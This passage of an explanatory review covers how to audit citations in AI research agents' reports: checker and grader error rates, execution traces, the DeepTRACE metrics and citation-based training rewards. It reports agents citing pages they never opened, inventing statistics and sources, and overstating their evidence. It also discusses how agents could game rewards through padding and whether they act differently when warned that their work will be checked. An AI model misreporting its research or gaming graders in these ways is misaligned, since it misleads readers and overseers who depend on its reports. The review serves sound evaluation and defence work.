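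The table shows some of the results. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 2% of references are bad, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference papers.

| Checker | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
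| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |

In 1,000 references with 20 bad ones, Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 18 of the bad ones and 151 of the 980 good ones. Most of its flags would be false alarms, so a person would have to check each one. A larger share of the flags would be right in reports with more bad references. If 13% were bad, about the rate of invented links from Google's agent, nearly half of the flags would be right.

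Access to databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more bad references but also led it to flag more good ones. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database has gaps. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it. They got much better results (99.0% of bad references flagged and 3.7% of good ones) by running a rule-based tool first and passing only the uncertain cases to a model. They developed the tool alongside the test, so these figures are a best case.

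Recent papers caused many false alarms. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of good references. Error rates can also change without notice. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of good references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

An earlier test by Xu and colleagues gave worse results. They asked 13 models whether each of 100 references was valid. Half were invalid, so giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%, but the models' average accuracy was 38%. The most accurate model, ERNIE, caught all the invalid references but also rejected 88% of the valid ones.

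The errors models miss most often are swapped authors and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. A careful person can find these by checking a database.

### Checking that sources support the claims

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight model graders on this step. They started with a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. For example, one edited claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. Six models labelled the 624 claim–citation pairs, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the disagreements.

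The graders rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the plain negations, but they were much worse at recognising good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the pairs in which the source supported the claim, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0%. Their published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the pairs in which it didn't, and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%.

These differences can change the verdict on a report. If 70% of its citations really supported their claims, GPT-5.4-mini would pass about 61% of them and GPT-OSS-120B about 38%. An auditor who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them:

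true share = (share passed − a) / (1 − a − r),

where a is the share of bad pairs that the grader accepts and r is the share of good pairs that it rejects. For GPT-OSS-120B, this gives (0.377 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.47), or 70%.

The error rates come from one deliberately difficult document, so an auditor should measure them again on a hand-labelled sample of the reports being audited. Adding more graders is not a substitute, because, as *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out, nothing ties the average of a panel with different thresholds to the right answer. Leung and colleagues report that when the six labelling models disagreed about support, each matched the human reviewer in only 43–67% of cases.

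If the grader in Onweller and colleagues' study was similarly strict, the 39–77% support rates they found are too low. Their ranking of models could also be wrong if the grader was stricter with some writing styles than others.

A grader also needs the text of the source. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three model graders rated how verifiable the citations in clinical answers were, without any outside data on the citations. Their agreement was slightly worse than chance, and the paper concludes that they were scoring how well referenced the text looked.

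### Graders that rely on an incomplete record

A page can support a claim and still be out of date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether model graders detect this, using 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. For each case, the grader received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, and an answer that cited the old one as current.

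In some runs, the grader also received a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers had removed half of the entries, so the record listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 citations to these standards each grader caught.

| Grader | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
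|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The graders had the same documents in every run, but the record led them to pass citations they would otherwise have rejected. When the researchers changed "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, the graders caught few of the citations they had been missing. They made no comment on most of the citations they missed. When the researchers added an option to report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24, and the other graders rarely or never used it.

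The warning also led GPT-5.5 to wrongly describe 8 of 48 standards as replaced when newer documents had only updated them. It made none of these mistakes when given the incomplete record without the warning. Shah and colleagues interpret this as the model going back to judging from the documents alone, rather than using the record better.

The test covers one kind of error in one collection, but the drops are large. An agent's list of "verified references" might have a similar effect on a grader. It would be safer for the grader to judge the documents before looking at the list.

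### Comparing citations with the trace

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, matched citations to logs of the pages that agents had opened. This is the most direct evidence so far on unread sources. On a set of 65 research questions, OpenAI's Luna 5.6 with web search opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). In about two-thirds of their reports, the models opened none of the pages they cited. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, roughly a short paragraph.

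An excerpt can be enough to support a simple claim, and opening a page doesn't guarantee the agent used it well. QUEST, an open research agent, opened 74% of its cited pages on the same questions, but its conclusions overstated the evidence about as much as Sonnet 5's did.

Auditors can also use the trace to check claims about method. If a report says "we reviewed 60 studies" and the trace shows 12 opened pages, the auditor has found a problem that checking the citations would not reveal. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* uses traces to discard any cited URL that the agent never retrieved. It also takes the text of each source from the trace, which avoids errors from pages that have since changed or gone behind a paywall.

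Many traces are incomplete. Google's agent doesn't reveal which pages it opened, so Singha Roy and colleagues could not include it in this comparison. The logs in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) record whether a paper appeared in the results and whether the agent tried to inspect it, but not everything the model saw.

Checking a full trace by hand is slow. Zhan and colleagues had two annotators review 20 runs, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. Even at 10–20 seconds per item, one pass took 25–50 hours in total, or 1.25–2.5 hours per run.

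### Missing evidence and repeated content

A report can cite every source accurately and still leave out half the evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes this point about agents whose early findings influence what they search for next. Checking individual citations won't reveal the problem, because the missing studies aren't cited.

Singha Roy and colleagues built a partial test. For each main conclusion in a report, one model collects passages from the cited documents that support it, and a "skeptic" model collects passages that limit or contradict it. A grader then scores the conclusion from 1 (a fair summary) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 means an important qualification is missing.

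On the 65 research questions, 29% of Luna's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 60% of Sonnet 5's and 93% of those from Google's agent. One agent wrote that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on data that varies between institutions. The cited studies showed that the method reduced the problem, but performance still fell as the data became more varied.

The exact percentages are doubtful. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions themselves, and one researcher confirmed only 62% of those that the grader had scored 3 or more. The grader also exaggerated the gap between agents. That researcher gave Luna's conclusions an average of 1.96 and those of Google's agent 2.71, while the grader gave them 1.71 and 3.04. Both ranked the agents in the same order.

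The skeptic searches only the documents that the report cites, so it can't find a study that the agent missed or left out. To find one, an auditor has to run new searches with the opposite wording, such as "semaglutide no reduction in hospital costs". A strong contrary study shows that the report is incomplete, but finding none is weaker evidence that the report is complete, because the auditor's searches may have missed one too.

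To find repetition, the auditor can group claims that make the same point and count each group once. The three discussions of UNESCO guidance in the OpenManus report would then count as one. The auditor can group sources the same way, so that ten news stories based on one press release count as one piece of evidence. Grouping won't catch irrelevant material that appears only once.

### DeepTRACE's two matrices

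*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automated several of these steps. It is the source of the widely quoted range of 40–80% for citation accuracy.

The method represents a report as two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't. In the support matrix S, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Comparing every statement with every source took a model grader about 80,000 judgements, but it shows when an agent had the right source and cited the wrong one.

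Multiplying the two matrices cell by cell leaves a 1 only where a citation is correct. So

citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC, and

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS.

The table lists all eight measures, with the results for the paper's own example, an answer with seven statements and five sources.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | An answer to a debated question lacks statements for or against | No |
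| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided and has the top score for confidence | No |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 6 of 7 |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 5 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 6 |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the statements | 3 of 5 |
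| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 4 of 7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting sources that the statements actually cite | 4 of 10 |

Two of the measures can reward the appearance of thoroughness. An agent can raise its citation thoroughness by citing every copy of the same press release. Source necessity should penalise that, but its algorithm (a minimum vertex cover) doesn't always. If two news stories support the same three statements, the algorithm counts both as necessary, even though one would be enough.

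Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine systems in August 2025. These are the results for the five deep research agents.

| Agent | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

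You.com's agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited. Some of the uncited sources supported statements in the answer, but the answer didn't show which ones.

The lower end of the 40–80% range may be a misprint. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, while its results table gives 50.3%. The paper also reports that Perplexity's answers had about six citations each, three or four of them accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support from any source. These results are consistent only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements, or if the averages cover different sets of answers. The model grader's judgements of support correlated only moderately with human judgements (0.62, on 100 cases).

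The one-sidedness results come from 168 debated questions, many of them leading, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. An agent that answers such a question as asked will give one side. But GPT-5's agent also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, so a user's wording could determine which side of the evidence they see. The measure is also lenient, since a single opposing statement among twenty makes an answer count as balanced.

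### How many pairs to check

An auditor who checks a random sample gets an estimate with a margin of error. Suppose that 18 of 60 claim–citation pairs fail, which is 30%. Wilson's formula gives the 95% interval as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.30, n is 60 and z is 1.96. The result is about 20–43%. At eight minutes a pair, the 60 checks take eight hours, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as long. An audit of this size can show that an agent has a serious problem, but it can't reliably separate an agent that fails 30% of the time from one that fails 20% of the time.

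The formula assumes that the pairs fail independently, but bad citations tend to cluster in bad reports. If the 60 pairs came from ten reports, six from each, and the correlation within reports were 0.2, the sample would give only as much information as 30 independent pairs, and the interval would widen to about 17–48%.

The sample also has to be random. Picking the citations that look suspicious will find more errors per hour, but it gives little evidence of how common errors are. A sensible audit uses a random sample to estimate the failure rate and separately checks every claim on which the conclusion depends.

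### Finding where an error entered

Many research agents are teams of smaller agents. A searcher collects and shortens pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compares each sub-agent's output with the material it received to find which one introduced an error.

The method starts with a faulty sentence in the final report and asks a series of questions about the orchestrator:

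- Do any passages in its input fully support the sentence? If not, the error is a hallucination.
- Do they still support it once the passages without citations are removed? If not, the orchestrator relied on uncited material.
- Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the error is a missing citation.
- Do its citations cover the passages it needs? If not, they are insufficient.

If the orchestrator passes, the method moves back to the sub-agent that wrote the supporting passages and repeats the questions. It stops at the first error or when it reaches an original web page. On 50 sentences, its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

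The researchers applied the method to three open systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench.

| System | Claims that their citations support | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The figures probably overstate the orchestrator's responsibility, because the method tests the orchestrator first. If a researcher invented a number and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method would attribute the error only to the orchestrator. In a separate test of sampled sentences from AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% and the orchestrator in 30.9%.

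Most errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent involved citations rather than invented facts. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a source. Mistakes like that make a report look worse than the research behind it, so inability explains them better than optimizing for appearance does.

TrajectoryKit's orchestrator, by contrast, repeatedly invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it. The researchers attribute this to the small model that runs the whole system, although they didn't test the system with a larger one. TrajectoryKit's quality score on DeepResearch Bench was still competitive with MS-Agent's.

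### Reports designed for auditing

Rasheed and colleagues want agents to make audits easier by recording, for each claim, which passages support or contradict it and what reasoning connects them. They call this claim-level auditability. A reviewer should be able to verify a claim using only the report, this record and the cited sources. Apart from audit effort, they propose three measures:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources.
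- **Provenance soundness** is the share of claim–citation pairs in which the source supports the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts among the retrieved sources that the report discloses.

In their example, an agent without such a record makes three claims from four sources and scores 0.33, 0.25 and 0. With a complete record, it scores 1 on all three. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and the measures remain a proposal.

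The main difficulty is deciding who writes the record. If the agent does, it can link a claim to a page it found after making the claim, and every link becomes another claim to check. If software copied the passages from saved pages instead, that would at least prove that the agent had access to them. Contradiction transparency also doesn't count conflicting studies that the agent never retrieved, so an agent could score well by searching narrowly.

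### Tests that separate appearance from inability

An audit can measure how often reports fail without explaining why. Researchers can learn more about the cause by changing one feature of the task and comparing the results.

One such test is to ask the agent unanswerable questions, as Naboulsi and Zhan et al. have both done. Better searching can't help when no source exists, so the test shows whether the agent will admit that it found nothing. An agent that invents an answer may be trying to look thorough, but it may also have learned to guess or to follow instructions too literally.

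Another test is Naboulsi's comparison of model responses to prompts with and without a request for citations. Obedience to that request could explain the result, and the models had no search tool, so researchers should repeat the test with research agents.

Reward hacking can be simpler to test for in programming, where researchers plant a loophole in a closed environment and software records whether the model uses it. Naboulsi points out that this doesn't work for citations, because a model can invent a reference at any time, and confirming that it did requires searching the published literature.

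A third test would give an agent the same task with and without a warning that someone will check its work. The warning should make unsupported citations less common if the agent can read its sources properly but usually doesn't, and should make little difference if it can't. This test is still a proposal for citations, and none of Naboulsi's four prompts included such a warning.

A warning could also work just by reminding the agent to be careful. To control for this, researchers could use two warnings of equal length, one saying that a reviewer will click every link and the other that a reviewer will read every cited page. If the warnings only act as reminders, the agent should improve about equally under both. If the agent responds to what the reviewer can see, it should fix its links under the first warning and its unsupported claims only under the second.

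The researchers would have to measure overall support as well as accuracy, since an agent could respond to either warning by citing less. They would also need about 290 independent pairs for each version of the task to detect a fall in unsupported citations from 30% to 20%. At eight minutes a pair, checking would take nearly 40 hours per version.

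## Training and design changes that reward real support

A developer can run some of these audit checks before a report reaches its reader, or use them to score answers during training. But each check is only a proxy for careful research, and an agent may score better just by finding a new way to look thorough.

### Checking links before delivery

The simplest remedy is urlhealth, the link checker that Rao and colleagues built. It requests a page and labels the link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They gave it to three models answering 435 of their expert questions. Each model could check its links and replace the bad ones over several rounds. The table shows the share of links that were dead or probably invented.

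| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The tool clearly helped, but probably by less than these figures suggest. It couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links in a full browser, 11% were dead. If that rate applies here, roughly 1–3% of the links were still dead after correction.

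The starting rates are uncertain too. On the full set of questions, the same study found dead-link rates of 8.5% for GPT-5.1, about half its rate in the table, and 9.4% for Claude, about twice its rate in the table. GPT-5.1 gave 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 on the full set. The 46 came from the search tool's records, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but some of the improvement may come from citing fewer pages rather than correcting bad links.

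A model also has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary experiment, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad. A developer could avoid this by having software delete flagged links.

The new proxy is whether a link works, and the experiment didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims. Onweller and colleagues' results suggest that many did not.

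Replacing a dead link could even make a false claim harder to spot. A reader who finds a dead link can at least tell that something is wrong. If an agent invents a claim along with its source and then replaces only the source, the reader loses that sign while the false claim remains. It would be safer for the agent to recheck the claim whenever its link fails, and to delete the claim if no source supports it.

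### Citing only pages the agent opened

Rao and colleagues also propose letting a model cite only pages it has visited, which would stop it from inventing addresses. They suspect that OpenAI's agent already does something similar, but they can't confirm this and haven't tested the idea. The closest evidence is from *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, in which models given a list of records almost never cited anything else.

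A strict version of this rule would remove most citations from some agents' reports. In Singha Roy and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 opened very few of the pages it cited, although some of those citations were probably sound. The rule would help most if agents responded by opening more pages.

An agent could also open pages without using them well, as QUEST seems to have done, so the number of pages opened would become a new proxy.

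A looser rule accepts any source that the agent's searches returned. Shao and colleagues use this rule in training, where part of the citation reward is the share of cited sources that match retrieved text. The rule penalises invented sources but still lets the agent cite sources it has not read.

### Rewarding support claim by claim

The rest of that citation reward depends on whether the sources support the claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* adapts the same method. A model grader gives each claim in the answer two scores:

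- **Recall (r)** is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it doesn't support it. A claim without a citation gets 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't.
- **Precision (p)** is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The claim's overall score is

F1 = 2rp / (r + p),

or 0 if both scores are 0. The answer's score is the average over all its claims. A short invented passage about semaglutide shows how this works.

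| Sentence | r | p | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited price that the source confirms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited saving that the source partly supports | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited saving that a relevant source doesn't support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited figure that needs a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited transition between topics | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.53. A relevant page that doesn't support the claim earns nothing, so this reward targets the failure that link checking misses. But partial support earns two-thirds of full credit, and the grading instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* let a source count as partial support even if it contradicts a small part of the sentence.

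The formula also rewards padding. A transition scores 1 because it needs no source, so adding five more transitions to this passage would raise its average from 0.53 to 0.77.

How much a reward for support affects training depends on its weight. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the average F1 makes up 12% of the total reward. Making six tool calls is worth 10%, whatever they return, and including any citation at all is worth 4%. Citing six different sources and spreading them evenly through the answer can add up to 2.4%. These bonuses are small, but training compares answers to the same question, so they could determine which of two otherwise equally good answers gets the higher reward.

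Half of the reward comes from the rubric, which has seven criteria on average. Meeting a typical criterion adds about 7% of the total reward, while one unsupported claim in a 20-claim answer removes about 0.6%. A false claim that led the grader to credit a criterion wrongly would therefore add about 12 times as much reward as it removed.

*DEEPRUBRIC* builds each question and its rubric from documents it has already retrieved, which makes the grader harder to fool. For factual criteria, which make up 58% of the total, the grader is given supporting evidence to check the answer against. The researchers tested these rubrics on 750 reports by changing three to five facts in each. The evidence-based rubrics scored the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written from the question and a search. False claims that no criterion covers could still go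 undetected.

Support improved greatly for both agents on a benchmark of scientific questions. In this table, precision measures how well sources support the statements that cite them, and recall measures how many of the statements that need a source have a valid one.

| Agent | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| Shao and colleagues, after imitation | 65.3 | 51.6 |
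| Shao and colleagues, after rubric training | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| *DEEPRUBRIC*, after imitation | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| *DEEPRUBRIC*, after rubric training | 91.5 | 72.2 |

These comparisons don't isolate the citation reward, because training also included the rubric score and other rewards. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, most of the improvement came from imitating 200 worked examples, before the model received any reward. The benchmark also measures support in much the same way as the training reward, so an agent could do well on both by staying close to its sources' wording.

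Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 of 1,900 training steps, because it had stopped improving results and was slowing training. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, their agent's citation precision fell from 90.6 to 88.6 and its recall from 76.1 to 73.7, while its rubric score rose from 84.8 to 89.6. These changes are small enough to be noise, but they are what we'd expect if citation support weakened once nothing directly rewarded it.

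Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs an existing Claude model through a fixed sequence of steps, had the best citation scores on this benchmark, at 92.4 for precision and 81.2 for recall. Good system design may therefore improve citations as much as a better training reward does.

### Training on what people want cited

The claim-by-claim reward requires a grader to decide which claims need a source. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) studied how people make that decision by showing 402 participants pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asking which sentence in each pair should have a citation. After removing faulty items, they had 2,596 pairs.

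The best of 11 models matched the participants' choices 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, by up to 22.6%. Most models chose sentences marked "citation needed" by Wikipedia editors more often than people did, possibly because the models had learned from those marks in their training data.

Ando and Harada then trained five models on half of the pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred choice in each pair more likely. Agreement with people rose by 9–12% from its starting level for three models and fell slightly for the other two, including the largest Llama model. Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often people would agree with each other or how much room the models had to improve.

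This training teaches a model where to put citations, but not how to judge whether the sources support the text. It could help if it leads an agent to check its figures more often. If the agent only adds more links, the training could make things worse by making the figures look better supported than they are.

The participants also didn't choose doubtful sentences more often. Averaged over the other categories, they chose medical sentences 63% of the time but sentences that editors had marked as dubious or disputed only 49% of the time. People seem to want citations where an error would matter, which is sensible, but they may not notice which claims are most likely to be wrong. A developer could use these preferences to decide which claims to check first and leave the checking to a separate grader.

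### Requiring a chain of evidence

A reward can be stricter when a question has one short answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on artificial questions that link several facts. A question of this type might ask for a novel whose author was born in a certain port and later taught a certain politician. A language model splits the question into separate statements, and each one counts only if it passes three checks:

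1. The answer names the people, places or works that the statement refers to.
2. The cited pages support the statement, judging by the text that the agent retrieved from them.
3. The statement connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

The reward is

R = 0.7A + 0.3AS,

where A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. S is the share of statements that count, divided by the highest share among the model's answers to that question. A correct answer with half as much valid evidence as the best one earns 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are.

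The researchers compared three versions of their larger agent on questions that all three had solved. Each question contained about ten statements.

| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported | Supported and connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Imitation, then reward for correct answers | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Imitation, then reward for correct answers and evidence | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

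Rewarding only correct answers led the agent to provide less support for its answers than it had before. Zhang and colleagues found that it often guessed from the last few clues without checking the others. The evidence reward reversed the drop in support, although nearly half of the statements still failed at least one check.

Accuracy improved as well. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, the agent with the evidence reward answered 24.8% of questions correctly when it could work with longer texts, compared with 18.9% for the agent rewarded only for correct answers. At least on these questions, developers don't seem to have to choose between better support and better answers.

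The researchers counted at most 20 cited pages, so an agent couldn't gain support by citing everything it found. The connection check stopped an agent from satisfying a statement with a person or place unrelated to its answer. When the researchers removed that check for a smaller agent, its BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

An agent can still attach a citation to the wrong sentence without penalty, because the grader pools the text of all the cited pages. The method also depends on questions that state their requirements. A request to research the economic impact of semaglutide, for example, doesn't list the facts a good report must establish.

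Zhang and colleagues argue that the training carries over to open-ended research, citing their larger agent's score of 42.0 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 39.3 for the agent rewarded only for correct answers. The higher score is weak evidence of better sourcing, since the benchmark's quality score doesn't measure whether the sources support the report.

### Writing new criteria during training

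For open-ended questions, Shao and colleagues change the rubric as the agent trains. The first criteria come from a web search on the question. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the agent's answers to the same question, along with the search results they are based on, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful content that the rubric had missed, and negative criteria subtract points for faults that have appeared in the answers.

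GPT-4.1's instructions limit negative criteria to clear mistakes, so an answer shouldn't lose points just for lacking something good. Each criterion must also separate better answers from worse ones. Software then removes any new criterion on which all the answers score the same and, of the rest, keeps those with the most varied scores.

Negative criteria could correct some of the imbalance in rubrics that mostly reward the presence of content. Shao and colleagues give two examples of faults that such criteria could target. An agent might copy search results word for word to raise its citation score, or it might write a long passage that meets the rubric and then add irrelevant statements with citations to collect the citation reward.

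They demonstrated the method by repeatedly training a model on one request for a survey of systems that retrieve documents before answering. Some of its answers unexpectedly contained Python code. New negative criteria penalised the code, which became less common than in a run with a single fixed criterion.

The overall benefit of changing the rubrics during training was small. After 650 steps, the agent averaged 58.2 across four benchmarks when trained with changing rubrics and 57.3 when trained with fixed ones, up from 54.2 before this training. The agent trained with changing rubrics did better on three benchmarks and slightly worse on HealthBench. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of negative criteria from that of positive ones, and the 0.9-point difference could be due to chance.

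The source of the initial criteria seems to have mattered more. In another comparison, fixed rubrics based on a search raised the average from 55.0 to 56.7, while rubrics a model wrote from memory raised it only to 55.2. The search-based criteria were more specific, with 56% stating a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22% of those written from memory. An agent can satisfy "discuss benchmarks" by mentioning benchmarks in general, but it has to know or find something to satisfy a criterion that names particular ones.

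This method can't penalise a fault that every answer shares. If all the answers overstate their evidence to the same degree, a criterion against overstatement gives them equal scores, so the software removes the criterion. The software could also remove a successful negative criterion after the fault disappears from every answer. The fault could then return and go unpenalised until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

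### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before any training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault, another model revises the rubric until the answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

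In one example, a rubric for a question about France checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric adds a check for that error.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0% for the best alternative method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out the bad answers.

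They then trained three small models on the rubrics and compared their answers with a fixed set of rival answers. The paper argues that the models improved by completing tasks better rather than by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. Its results only partly support this. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, rose by 11.9 points, but by only 4.7 after adjusting for length. The adjustment made almost no difference for the smallest model.

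These experiments didn't involve cited reports. For a research agent, the attacking model could write a polished report with invented sources, and the repair might add a criterion requiring real ones. A grader that can't look up the sources still couldn't apply that criterion. The repaired rubric also covers only faults that the attacking model produces and the judge detects.

### Penalising length

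None of these experiments tested a length penalty on cited reports, and the evidence from other tasks is mixed. A length reward kept instructions short in *How2Everything*, but shorter medical answers were hardly more appropriate in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

A hard limit can also affect the research itself. Zhang and colleagues give no reward to a run that exceeds its limit on text or tool calls, and early in training their agents responded by making fewer tool calls. The researchers interpret this as more efficient searching, but a limit on the whole run could also discourage an agent from checking its claims. A limit on the report alone would avoid that problem.

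The size of the length penalty matters too. Suppose each of ten criteria is worth 0.1 and the penalty is 0.05 for every extra 500 words. A model would still gain by writing 500 more words to meet one more criterion. A penalty large enough to prevent this might lead the model to optimize for brevity instead and cut qualifications, which take up space and rarely earn points.

It might be better to penalise repeated claims instead of length, so that a report could still be as long as its question required.

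### Giving credit for admitted gaps

Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing suggests that an agent should get a higher reward for admitting that it found no evidence than for making something up. Most of the rewards described here don't do this. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives zero to both "I could not find the answer" and a confident wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting failure whenever the guess might be right.

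*DEEPRUBRIC* drops any part of a training question for which it can't find supporting documents. This makes the criteria more reliable but gives the agent little practice with questions on which evidence is missing. An agent that admits a gap, with a sentence such as "we found no cost data for Brazil", could even lose citation points if the grader decided that the sentence needed a source.

In Naboulsi's experiment, models cited much less often when told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The experiment changed the prompt, not the training, and the models probably dropped some real references along with the fake ones.

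A developer could train an agent to admit when evidence is missing by including questions that lack evidence and giving credit for identifying the gap. The credit would have to depend on more than the admission, because rewarding every admission could teach an agent to give up quickly, as the agents from Qwen and Salesforce seem to have done in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

Before giving an agent credit, a grader could check the trace to confirm that the agent searched for the missing evidence. The grader would need to judge whether the searches were suitable, because an agent rewarded for the number of searches could run 20 useless ones and then report that it found nothing.
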